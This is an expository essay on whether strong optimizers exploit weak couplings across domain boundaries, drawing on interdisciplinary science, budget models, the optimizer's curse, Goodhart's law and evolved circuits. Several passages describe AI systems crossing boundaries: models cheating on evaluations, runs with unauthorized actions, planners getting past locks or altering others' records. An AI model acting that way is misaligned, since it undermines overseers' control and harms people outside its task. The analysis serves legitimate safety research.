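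Studies that directly measure the mixing of disciplines give less consistent results. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* covers 9.2 million papers. According to the summary in *International Research Collaboration* (2018), papers that cited both disciplines in a pair had a higher impact in about 70 per cent of the pairs examined. But the paper also cites an earlier comparison of Dutch physics programmes, in which those that published more outside physics had less impact than those at the core of the field. The gap shrank after adjusting for different citation habits.

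### Two discoveries that crossed fields

In the early 1950s many biologists suspected that genes were made of DNA, but nobody knew its structure. The decisive measurements came from X-ray crystallography, which physicists had developed from 1912 to find the positions of atoms in crystals. Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist who had studied coal, and her student Raymond Gosling photographed DNA fibres at King's College London. A picture from May 1952 showed the X-shaped pattern that a helix produces. The helix repeated every 34 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and its units were 3.4 ångströms apart, so each turn had ten units.

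Francis Crick, a former physicist, had recently helped work out how helices scatter X-rays. He and the biologist James Watson obtained Franklin's results without her knowledge, and Crick concluded from the symmetry of the crystals that the molecule's two strands run in opposite directions. They also knew of the chemist Erwin Chargaff's finding that DNA contains equal amounts of adenine and thymine, and of guanine and cytosine. Another chemist, Jerry Donohue, told Watson that the textbooks showed some of these bases in the wrong form. Using the correct forms, Watson saw that adenine fits thymine and guanine fits cytosine. He and Crick published the double helix in April 1953.

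Crossing fields wasn't enough by itself. Linus Pauling, one of the world's leading structural chemists, used similar methods and published a triple helix for DNA two months before Watson and Crick published the double helix. His model was wrong, partly because it put the phosphate groups in the middle and gave them hydrogen atoms that they lose in water.

The second case comes from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary *Bias against Novelty in Science*, which uses it as an example of novel research. Leo Szilard, a nuclear physicist, turned to biology after the Second World War. At the time, biologists could grow large groups of human cells in a dish, but a single cell usually died, so they couldn't grow a colony from one cell. Szilard suggested to the biologist Theodore Puck that a lone cell should have neighbours. In 1955 Puck and Philip Marcus surrounded single cells with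 X-rayed cells that could not multiply but kept the single cells alive. Szilard's suggestion needed hardly any nuclear physics, so he may have brought from his old field a way of approaching problems more than a particular theory.

### The pivot penalty

A list of famous scientists who changed fields leaves out those who changed fields and achieved little. *The pivot penalty in research* (Ryan Hill, Dashun Wang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) includes both. Using about 26 million papers, it compares the journals a paper cites with those the same researcher had cited before. Its "pivot" measure runs from 0, for the same mix of journals, to 1, for no overlap.

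Impact fell steeply as researchers moved further from their earlier work. Among recent papers, about 7.4 per cent of those closest to a researcher's earlier work were in the top 5 per cent by citations, compared with about 2.2 per cent of those furthest from it. This drop appeared in nearly every field and in patents, and it has grown over the past five decades.

People might change direction because their work is going badly, which would produce the same pattern. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that researchers did not choose, such as the retraction of a study they had built on. Researchers who moved further after such an event still had less impact. Among those who wrote about COVID-19, the researchers who moved furthest to do so also had less impact.

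Other evidence suggests that the deepest changes in science often start inside a field. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, analysed 41 million papers with a disruption index,

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only its references. D is close to 1 if a paper replaces its sources and below zero if later authors mostly cite it alongside them. Watson and Crick's paper scores 0.96, and the 2001 draft of the human genome −0.005.

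Papers with more unusual combinations tended to have lower D, even when Li and colleagues compared versions of the same paper. They also asked twenty scientists for landmark breakthroughs and found that each of the ten papers chosen had displaced a dominant idea on its own topic. The most-cited reference in Watson and Crick's paper is Pauling's triple helix, so by this measure the double helix displaced an idea on its own topic. But Watson and Crick relied on physics and chemistry, so a high D doesn't show that a discovery needed only one field. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) had argued that novel papers do disrupt science, but slowly. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a breakthrough.

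### How both findings can hold

Uzzi and colleagues measured how unusual a paper's combination of sources is, while Hill and colleagues measured how far its authors had moved from their earlier work. A physicist and a biologist who write a paper together can combine sources that are rarely cited together without either leaving their own field. Papers by three or more authors contained unusual pairs of sources in 49.7 per cent of cases, against 36.1 per cent for single authors, and were no less conventional overall. A person who moves to a new field alone loses the conventional core that the most successful papers have, and Hill and colleagues found that papers further from their authors' earlier work draw less on established combinations of knowledge.

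*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) examines expeditions, in which scientists publish for an audience far from their own field. The most surprising expeditions in biomedicine were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be among the 10 per cent most cited. This result may be compatible with the pivot penalty, because expeditions are measured by the distance between scientists' past work and their new audience, while pivots are measured by changes in the sources they use. A statistician who applies her usual methods to a medical problem may reach a distant audience while changing her sources only a little.

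Survivorship bias also favours expeditions, because Shi and Evans could include only papers that passed peer review. Suppose scientists write 1,000 papers for their own field and 1,000 for a distant one. Reviewers accept 600 of the home-field papers, of which 60 become hits, and 100 of the expedition papers, of which 35 become hits. A published expedition paper is then 3.5 times as likely to be a hit as a published home-field paper, but only 3.5 per cent of all the expedition papers written become hits, compared with 6 per cent of the home-field papers.

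Wang and colleagues built a milder form of this selection into their measure. To exclude trivial combinations, they counted a new pair of journals only if another paper used it within the next three years, though they checked how much their main results depended on this requirement. Selection of this kind cannot explain the pivot penalty. Hill and colleagues found that work further from a researcher's past is also less likely to be published, so the full penalty is probably larger than published papers suggest.

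Nobel-winning papers in Shi and Evans's data combined unusual topics but cited a less surprising mix of journals than average. Shi and Evans attribute this to prize committees, which may undervalue work from outside a field. The pattern could also mean that many great discoveries need only one field's literature.

The pivot penalty may be the least relevant of these findings to an AI. People face it partly because learning a new field takes years and reviewers distrust newcomers. A model trained on the literature of every field at once has no earlier speciality to leave, so the penalty that discourages human researchers from changing fields gives little reason to expect an AI to stay in one.

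### What AI discoveries have drawn on

Some early AI discoveries clearly came from searching deeply within one field. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic test selects the versions that score best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. Anyone can check the result by doing the algebra, and mathematicians soon did. The search needed an exact test and a very large number of attempts, but no ideas from distant sciences.

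In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that he had marked them as open because he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers. Its wide search of the literature was useful, but it had not discovered the solutions itself.

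A stronger case came in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a result on Erdős problem 728, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. Software checked every step of the proof. The proof relies mainly on a nineteenth-century theorem about the number of carries when two numbers are added, and both the theorem and the problem belong to number theory.

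The evidence from biology is less independent. Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and rank hypotheses, suggested that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by taking tails from different viruses. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had reached the same conclusion but not yet published it. However, *New Scientist* reported that the team had given the system a 2023 paper that already described these pieces of DNA taking virus tails.

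The same system proposed drugs for scarring of the liver, including vorinostat, a cancer drug that blocks the same enzymes as valproic acid. Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford University found that vorinostat reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. An outside specialist told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already known to work against scarring, so the idea may not be a new import from cancer research. Both laboratories were working with Google, so these tests are not independent replications.

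These examples are few, and developers choose which successes to publicize. They show that a system can get new results without drawing on distant fields, but not how the largest results will arise. Human scientists' use of AI is no better a guide. *Risky Business*, an article from the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), reports a 2026 study in which AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas, but that result reflects the incentives of the people using the tools. A more direct test would be to remove the literature of distant fields from a system's training data and measure how much worse its discoveries become.

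### Breadth of knowledge and reach of action

Even if the test showed a large loss, so that the best chemistry system had to know physics, biology and economics, the system would not necessarily have to act on anything outside chemistry. For example, Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, uses a quantity modelled on entropy, which comes from physics, but the proof did not require him to do anything to gases or engines.

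Knowledge of a single field can also have widespread effects. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student in computer science, needed to know very little outside his own subject to write a program that exploited a few flaws in common networked software. After he released it, the program copied itself far more often than he intended and disrupted thousands of computers across the United States.

An AI could in principle read from every field and act in only one, because borrowing an idea affects only the borrower. A chemist who reads a physics paper learns something without changing physics. In Simon's building, by contrast, heat that warms one room cools the other, so neither room can affect the other without being affected itself.

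The separation is easiest to keep for knowledge that somebody has already written down. Watson and Crick could not have worked out the double helix from published work alone, because they needed Franklin's new measurements. A system that needs a measurement nobody has made must run an experiment or persuade somebody else to run it, so its search for knowledge gives it a reason to act outside its domain.

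A planner with broad knowledge can also find more ways to act. A chemistry system, for example, could plan to get its enzyme made sooner by altering a supplier's order book only if it also knew about business software. Developers could withhold such knowledge, but this might make the system worse at its own science. In the table of hit rates, the rate for conventional papers was about a third lower without unusual sources than with them. If even part of that difference is causal, developers who want the best results have a reason to leave the system's knowledge broad and restrict its actions instead. Whether the system would gain by getting around those restrictions depends on what it could achieve by acting outside its field, which can't be determined from reference lists.

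## Does strong optimization seek out the weak couplings?

A planner could act across a weak coupling deliberately or by mistake. It may know about the coupling and use it once good options inside its domain run short. Or its model of the world may omit the coupling, and its search may favour the plans that the model gets most wrong. A better model prevents such mistakes but also reveals more couplings that the planner can use deliberately.

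### When good options inside the domain run short

Consider a planner with a budget B, which could be money, hours or computing power. It spends x inside its domain and y on something across the boundary, and its result is

√x + 0.01y, where x + y = B

Effort inside the domain has diminishing returns, and quadrupling it only doubles the result. Each unit of effort spent across the boundary adds only 0.01, but this return does not diminish.

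The planner spends each unit where it adds the most. After x units inside the domain, one more unit there adds 1/(2√x). This is 0.05 after 100 units, five times the 0.01 that a unit adds outside, and it falls to 0.01 after 2,500. The planner therefore spends its first 2,500 units inside the domain and any remaining units outside, so it crosses the boundary only if its budget is larger than 2,500.

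| Budget | Share spent across the boundary | Result | Result if the planner stays inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 2,500 | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 75 | 70.7 |
| 10,000 | 75% | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.75% | 10,025 | 1,000 |

The coupling is equally weak in every row. Anyone who tested this planner with budgets up to 2,500 would see perfect confinement and no sign of what it would do with a larger budget.

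If each outside unit adds ε instead of 0.01, the planner starts to cross at a budget of 1/(4ε²). A coupling ten times weaker than 0.01 raises this threshold a hundredfold, to 250,000, which may be more than many planners will ever have. But the threshold is finite for any ε above zero. This is compatible with the guarantees for local policies. Those guarantees limit how much distant events change the value of a given policy, but not how much a planner could gain by adopting a new one.

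The example depends on returns that diminish inside the domain and stay constant outside. If each inside unit always added 0.02, the planner would never leave.

### What stops the crossing and what only delays it

A cap on y limits what the planner can gain across the boundary, whatever its budget. If it can use at most 1,000 units there, it can gain at most 10. With a budget of 10,000 it scores 104.9, compared with 125 without the cap. With a budget of a million it scores 1,009.5, less than 1 per cent more than it would score by staying inside. But the cap is a boundary that people have to enforce.

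A coupling that saturates has the same effect without anyone's help. Suppose y units of outside effort add 10 × (1 − e^(−y/1,000)) to the score. The gain starts at 0.01 per unit, and the total never exceeds 10. With a budget of 10,000, the planner then spends about 660 units across the boundary and scores 101.5. With a budget of a million, it spends only 0.3 per cent of the budget there. Many real couplings saturate. Once the baker has a bus stop outside her door, for example, further spending on bus routes brings her few extra customers.

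However, a planner may have many such couplings to choose from. With 1,000 of them, each saturating at 10, a planner with a budget of 10,000 can spread its outside effort so thinly that none gets close to saturating. It then scores about 124.7, almost as much as with the original coupling. We could rely on saturation only if we knew that the couplings were few as well as limited.

A lock or a password takes a fixed amount of the planner's budget to get past, so it only delays the crossing. In the original example, a planner with a budget B above 2,500 gains 0.01 × (√B − 50)² by crossing. If getting past the lock uses 2,500 units, crossing is worthwhile once the budget exceeds 10,000 instead of 2,500. If it uses 5,000 units, that threshold rises to about 14,600.

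### Search favours the plans that a model gets wrong

In all of these examples the planner knows what its outside effort will achieve, but real planners work from estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that when a planner chooses the option with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average). This happens because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if its value was overestimated.

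Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate of their value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so the decision-maker can expect to be disappointed by that much. With 30 options, the disappointment grows to about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. With a million, it would be nearly 5. A wider search therefore makes the winning estimate less reliable, even though the individual estimates are no worse.

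The effect is smaller when the options really differ, because a good option can then win on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007) had to correct their figures for this case after a reader found that an error in their simulation had made the disappointment look too small:

| Gap between the options' true values | Chance of choosing the best | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment |
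|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The curse matters for confinement because a planner's estimates are probably worse outside its domain than inside. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated the problem with ten boxes of coins. One box has a reliable label and holds 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels can be wrong by almost 20 coins in either direction, and the highest is 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label therefore gets 45 coins instead of 50.

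A planner can face the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans inside its domain, whose estimated values have errors with a standard deviation of 1, to ten plans outside, whose errors have a standard deviation of 10. If all the plans are worthless, one of the ten outside plans will still have the highest estimate about 99 per cent of the time. The planner then crosses the boundary for no gain, and people on the other side bear the effects of a plan that doesn't work.

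Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior expectation by Bayes' rule. If true values vary around zero with standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

estimate × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ = 1, an outside plan's estimate of 20 with σ = 10 shrinks to about 0.2. An inside plan's estimate of 3 with σ = 1 shrinks to 1.5, so the planner now stays inside. Careful optimization therefore favors familiar territory when the planner knows where its model is poor.

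The correction works only if the planner has roughly the right σ. A planner whose model omits a coupling may treat inaccurate estimates as accurate. One commenter on the article hoped this would be less of a problem for a superintelligence than for people. Another expected it to be just as serious, because the universe will always be more complex than any model of it.

### How a negligible term becomes a large one

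The optimizer's curse is closely related to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen:

- In the regressional variant, selecting for a high measure also selects for lucky errors, as in the optimizer's curse.
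- In the extremal variant, selection leads to unusual situations where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
- In the causal variant, intervening changes the relationship. Someone who uses a model of wind speed to place windmills may build so many that they slow the wind.
- In the adversarial variant, somebody with other goals exploits the measure. In a story that may not be true, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

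The extremal variant of Goodhart's law bears most directly on near-decomposability. Manheim and Garrabrant describe modellers who leave out terms because those terms are small in every region observed so far. Selection then moves the system to a region where they are large. Leaving out the links of size ε between subsystems is the same kind of approximation.

Suppose, for instance, that a planner's model predicts that an action of size u achieves a result of u, when the true result is u − 0.001u². The missing term might represent neighbours' responses to the planner's actions. Everyone's experience comes from actions of size 10 or less, for which the model is wrong by at most 1 per cent. An action of size 500 achieves only half of what the model predicts, and an action of size 1,000 achieves nothing. The model still predicts the best result for the largest action, so a planner that trusts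 the model will choose the action for which the missing term matters most.

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a case in which the relationship changes. Wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a model that fits every measurement near the ground can fail higher up. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up. The problem doesn't arise in typical outcomes, but optimizing too hard leads away from them.

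How much damage the errors do depends on how common the extreme ones are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model,

M = G + ξ

in which G is the true value, M the measure and ξ (the Greek letter xi) the error. If the errors follow a normal bell curve, the law is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge true values, the law can become strong. Among the options with the highest M, a higher M then goes with a *lower* G.

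Neglected couplings could plausibly produce errors with thick tails, because a coupling may have no effect on almost all plans but decide the outcome of a few. Suppose one plan in 1,000 relies on something the model omits and therefore looks better than the rest. A search through 100 plans has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a plan and choosing it, and a search through 5,000 has about a 99 per cent chance.

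### An objective that leaves something out

A planner with a perfect model of the world can still cause harm if its objective omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, which the model represents by a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the world and C increases with each attribute.

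Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they tell the system to maximize only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which brings the total down to about 14.1, lower than at the start.

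Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name:

- Utility and the use of resources both rise with every attribute.
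- The robot pushes its own objective as high as the constraint allows, or without limit if there is no maximum.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The last condition fails in the calculation above because diversity and well-being stop at zero, which keeps the loss small. It would hold for an attribute such as a stable climate if the harm from losing it far outweighs anything the robot could gain for its owner.

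A complete natural boundary would also keep the theorem from applying. If revenue and engagement drew on one pool of resources, and diversity and well-being on another, then cutting diversity would free nothing that the system could use. The theorem requires C to rise with every attribute, and in this case it would not. The theorem would still apply if the link were merely weak. If diversity used even a thousandth of a unit of the shared resource, the system could gain slightly by cutting diversity, and a system that optimizes completely would do so. The theorem concerns what happens eventually, so we cannot infer from it whether a planner with a limited budget would get that far.

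Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine ways to prevent the loss. If the robot must keep every omitted attribute exactly as it was, any gain in its objective is a gain for the person. They concede that this is hard to arrange when the omitted attributes are many and unknown, which is why a natural boundary would be useful.

Alternatively, the person can update the objective regularly. This guarantees improvement until the attributes matter about equally, if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, and does not interfere with the updates. Without some assumption about waste, the robot might destroy a lot of something valuable for a tiny gain, so the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once.

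### Circuits that used their surroundings

In two experiments with evolved electronics, a search found physical couplings that engineers normally ignore. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a genetic algorithm to configure a square of 100 cells on a chip that a computer can rewire. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1 kilohertz from one of 10 kilohertz. Its configuration took 1,800 bits, and it had no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary, and many people thought the task impossible.

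The algorithm kept 50 designs at a time and tested each on the real chip for about five seconds. It favoured designs whose average output voltage differed most between the two tones. After about 4,100 generations the best design worked perfectly, and Thompson stopped the run at 5,000.

Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered by fixing their outputs at constant values. He could fix all but 32 of the 100 cells without making the circuit worse. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the circuit's output, but fixing them still made it perform worse. One was essential to good performance even though its own output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

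Engineers make digital chips predictable by driving each gate fully on or fully off, so that small disturbances hardly matter. The evolved circuit's gates instead behaved as continuously varying amplifiers, which probably made weak influences between neighbours much more important. Thompson explained that human designers divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels, because they could not otherwise understand the result. They therefore build nearly decomposable systems to suit their own limits, and those limits did not apply to the genetic algorithm.

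This freedom made the circuit sensitive to its working conditions. It worked across the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7 per cent. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal of its own. The algorithm could connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. Oscillation was so unlikely to arise by chance that Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. Of 20 runs, ten produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency.

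Some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They seem to have used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, picking up radio waves from computers in the laboratory and amplifying them. They scored well because the signals stayed stable for the two milliseconds that each measurement took. Other circuits depended on other equipment in the room. In earlier experiments, some had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, although the power supply had extensive filters.

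Neither algorithm had a model of the world, so neither could leave out the couplings as the engineers' model did. Each tried designs and kept those with high scores. The search wasn't especially strong either. Thompson's run needed about 250,000 tests in a space of some 10⁵⁴² possible configurations. A weak search can find a weak coupling if the coupling is nearby and the designs are tested in the physical world.

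Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmers must decide in advance which outside influences can reach the circuit. Running a search in simulation is therefore a practical way for developers to limit it, but it makes the designs less reliable. When the experimenters simulated some of the real oscillators, including all the stray electrical effects they expected, the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

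### Tests of current models

Today's language models can also look for gaps in how people evaluate them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when a system optimizes an imperfect scoring model. It described its experiments as unlikely to capture adversarial effects, because the systems were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately, and warned that its results might not extend to more capable systems.

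Evaluators now have to allow for such behaviour. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, reports a system's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the system completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both counting cheating as success and not counting it, but did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a system passes 60 per cent of eight-hour tasks but cheats in a third of those passes. Its time horizon is longer than eight hours if evaluators count every pass, but shorter if they count only the 40 per cent of tasks it passed without cheating.

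In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026, 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent) contained actions that nobody had authorized. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 5 to 14 per cent. At 8 per cent, a user who gave such a system ten similar tasks would have a better than even chance of at least one unauthorized action.

Neither test establishes that stronger optimization leads to more crossings. To find out, evaluators could give the same system the same tasks with increasing amounts of time and computing power, and count how often it crosses the boundary at each level. If the budget example is a good guide, the rate could stay near zero at the lower levels and then rise quickly.

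### Natural boundaries and badly built ones

The circuit experiments are the clearest cases of optimization crossing natural boundaries. Nobody had built a barrier between the chip's neighbouring cells, or between the computers and the evolved radio. Engineers had neglected these couplings because they are usually too weak to matter. But the radio also depended on a flawed score. If Layzell had been able to reward only true oscillation, the circuits would have gained little by amplifying stray signals.

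The soldering iron affected the oscillators through the power supply's filters, a built barrier that let small disturbances through. The oscilloscope was a flaw in the test, because it became part of the circuit when the experimenters attached it. Cheating and unsanctioned actions by language models also involve built boundaries. Cheating exploits a gap between a score and the work it is supposed to measure, and an unsanctioned action breaks a rule that people made.

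The evidence about today's most capable systems therefore mostly concerns boundaries that people built, and better tests and tighter permissions could strengthen many of these. The evidence about natural boundaries comes from much simpler searches and from couplings over very short distances, so the radio on a laboratory bench is not good evidence that an AI designing enzymes will find a use for the banking system.

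### Rich domains and bounded tasks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, holds that almost all real-world domains are rich in strategies people have not foreseen. On this view, the circuits are typical. Thompson's chip was about as simple and well understood as an engineered object can be, yet it contained influences its designers had not accounted for. A more capable planner would examine far more complicated systems far more thoroughly, so people should not expect to have listed all the couplings it could use.

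The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that highly capable AI does not have to be an agent with open-ended goals, because people mostly want particular tasks done with limited resources and by a certain time, and separate systems can do them. He also argued that strong optimization can constrain a system. If developers optimize it to do a bounded task using few resources, anything it does beyond the task wastes them.

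The budget example supports Drexler for modest targets. Instead of the highest possible result, let the planner look for the cheapest way to reach a fixed one:

| Target | Cost of staying inside | Cost of the cheapest plan | Spent across the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 60 | 3,600 | 3,500 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 5,000 |

For a target of 50 or less, the cheapest plan stays inside no matter how large the planner's budget is. A more thorough search for savings only makes the planner more likely to find that plan.

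Formal domains also provide evidence that superhuman results do not always require a planner to cross a boundary. Go engines have been stronger than any human player for years, and mathematics systems have reached near-perfect scores on some very difficult tests. Both can do this without acting on anything outside the game or the problem. But a Go engine, like Stockfish, has no means of acting outside its game, so we can learn little from its success about a planner that could also send messages or spend money.

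The rules of Go confine play to the board, but they do not prevent one optimizer from finding errors in another's model. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. The program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, by leading the game into positions that KataGo misjudged. It otherwise played poorly and lost to human amateurs.

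Yudkowsky's side can also reply that some goals only look bounded. For example, an optimizer trying to win at chess might amass computing power to be more certain of its moves. Drexler's proposal addresses this partly by limiting the planner's resources, which leaves little for pursuing extra certainty. This works as long as the planner cannot acquire more resources.

A more demanding target also requires a stronger barrier. In the example, crossing the boundary saves 100 units for a target of 60, so a barrier that adds more than 100 units to the crossing would keep the planner inside. For a target of 100, crossing saves 2,500 units, so the barrier would have to add 25 times as much.

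## Does technology work by amplifying weak couplings?

Simon treated nerve cells and telephone wires as exceptions to the rule that strongly interacting parts sit close together. He didn't explain how they carry strong interactions so far, and a signal in a plain wire weakens with distance. If it loses half its power in every 5 kilometres of cable, it halves 20 times over 100 kilometres, leaving about a millionth. Telephone engineers therefore added repeaters, which strengthen the signal along the way. If a repeater every 20 kilometres multiplies the power by 16, the signal can travel any distance. A nerve fibre does something similar, since each stretch of its membrane uses stored energy to renew the pulse.

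The natural boundary between two distant towns disappeared once people had a reason to talk across it and a device that let them.

### Ways to enlarge a small effect

Engineers have several ways to make a negligible coupling matter:

- In a chain reaction, each event sets off more than one further event of the same kind.
- With gain, a weak signal controls energy from a stronger source, as a hand on a tap controls the water main.
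- With resonance, small pushes arrive in step with a system's own rhythm and add up, as they do on a child's swing.
- With accumulation, many copies of a weak source act together.
- Removing noise lets a detector pick out a signal that was there all along.

Averaging is the simplest way to reduce noise. If a signal has size 1 and each measurement has random noise of size 100, the average of N measurements has noise of 100/√N. Ten thousand measurements reduce the noise to the size of the signal, and a million reduce it to a tenth of that. Better sensors also reduce noise. *Microtesla MRI with dynamic nuclear polarization* (2009) describes superconducting sensors whose noise in a measurement of about a second is roughly 50 billion times weaker than the Earth's magnetic field.

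Removing noise doesn't make a faint effect larger. But someone who can detect the effect can amplify its signal enough to act on it, as a Geiger counter amplifies the signal from a single radioactive decay.

### Chain reaction: eighty doublings

In ordinary matter, chemistry and the atomic nucleus hardly affect each other. People can burn uranium, melt it or dissolve it in acid without noticeably changing how fast its nuclei decay. Breaking a covalent bond takes about 4 eV, whereas Meitner and Frisch (1939) calculated in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* that a uranium nucleus releases about 200 MeV when it splits, some 50 million times as much. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid whose electric charge almost cancels its surface tension, so one extra neutron can make it divide into two smaller drops, which then repel each other.

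One fission is still tiny on a human scale. Its energy could lift a one-milligram grain of sand by about three thousandths of a millimetre. But each fission also releases two or three neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, a single fission leads on average to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

This comes to 10 fissions for k = 0.9 and 1,000 for k = 0.999. If k is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the reaction can grow until the fuel runs low, the material flies apart or somebody stops it.

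If k is 2, the number of fissions doubles in each generation and passes 10²⁴ after 80 doublings. According to *Explosive chain reaction*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), this takes a millionth of a second. About a kilogram of uranium splits, releasing as much energy as 18,000 tons of TNT.

Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium, in 1942. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016), k reached 1.0006 and the pile ran at half a watt, which takes about 16 billion fissions a second. Cadmium rods controlled the reaction by absorbing neutrons. A man pulling a rod by hand could therefore change what happened in billions of nuclei, and those nuclei warmed the graphite around them. Inside the pile, the states of the two scales were coupled in both directions, although the laws of chemistry were as independent of nuclear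 physics as before.

### Gain: one atom in ten million

Physicists at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, built the first transistor in 1947 because the company wanted a better amplifier for its telephone network. Most transistors today are made of silicon, which conducts poorly when pure. Each silicon atom uses all four of its outer electrons in bonds with its neighbours, and Simon thought that such exhausted bonds made the remaining links weak. At room temperature, heat frees only about 10¹⁰ electrons in a cubic centimetre that contains 5 × 10²² atoms.

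A phosphorus atom has five outer electrons. When it replaces a silicon atom, four of them form bonds and the fifth easily comes loose. Engineers call such added atoms dopants. All About Circuits, an electronics textbook, notes that one dopant atom for every 10 million silicon atoms can be enough. That is about 5 × 10¹⁵ dopant atoms per cubic centimetre, so the number of free electrons rises about 500,000-fold, and the silicon conducts several hundred thousand times as well.

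Doping makes silicon sensitive, but the gain comes from arranging doped layers. In one common design, a layer called the base separates two others, the emitter and the collector. A small current into the base lets electrons flow into it from the emitter. Because the base is thin and lightly doped, about 99 in 100 of these electrons reach the collector before anything captures them. The base current thus controls a collector current about 100 times as large, and course notes from Kiel University describe gains of "easily 100 or more". Three such stages in a row could turn a millionth of an ampere into an ampere.

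As in the Geiger counter, the extra energy comes from the power supply. Organizations have this kind of gain too. An emailed order takes almost no energy to send, yet it can put a lorry carrying 20 tonnes of steel on the road.

### Resonance: ten protons in a million

The nucleus of a hydrogen atom is a single proton, which behaves like a tiny magnet. In 1952 Felix Bloch and Edward Purcell won the Nobel Prize in Physics for measuring this magnetism in ordinary matter. In his *Award ceremony speech*, Hulthén said a nucleus's field was so weak that physicists had barely guessed it existed 15 or 20 years earlier. The practical use he gave for measuring it was chemical analysis. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which lets doctors see inside the body, came decades later.

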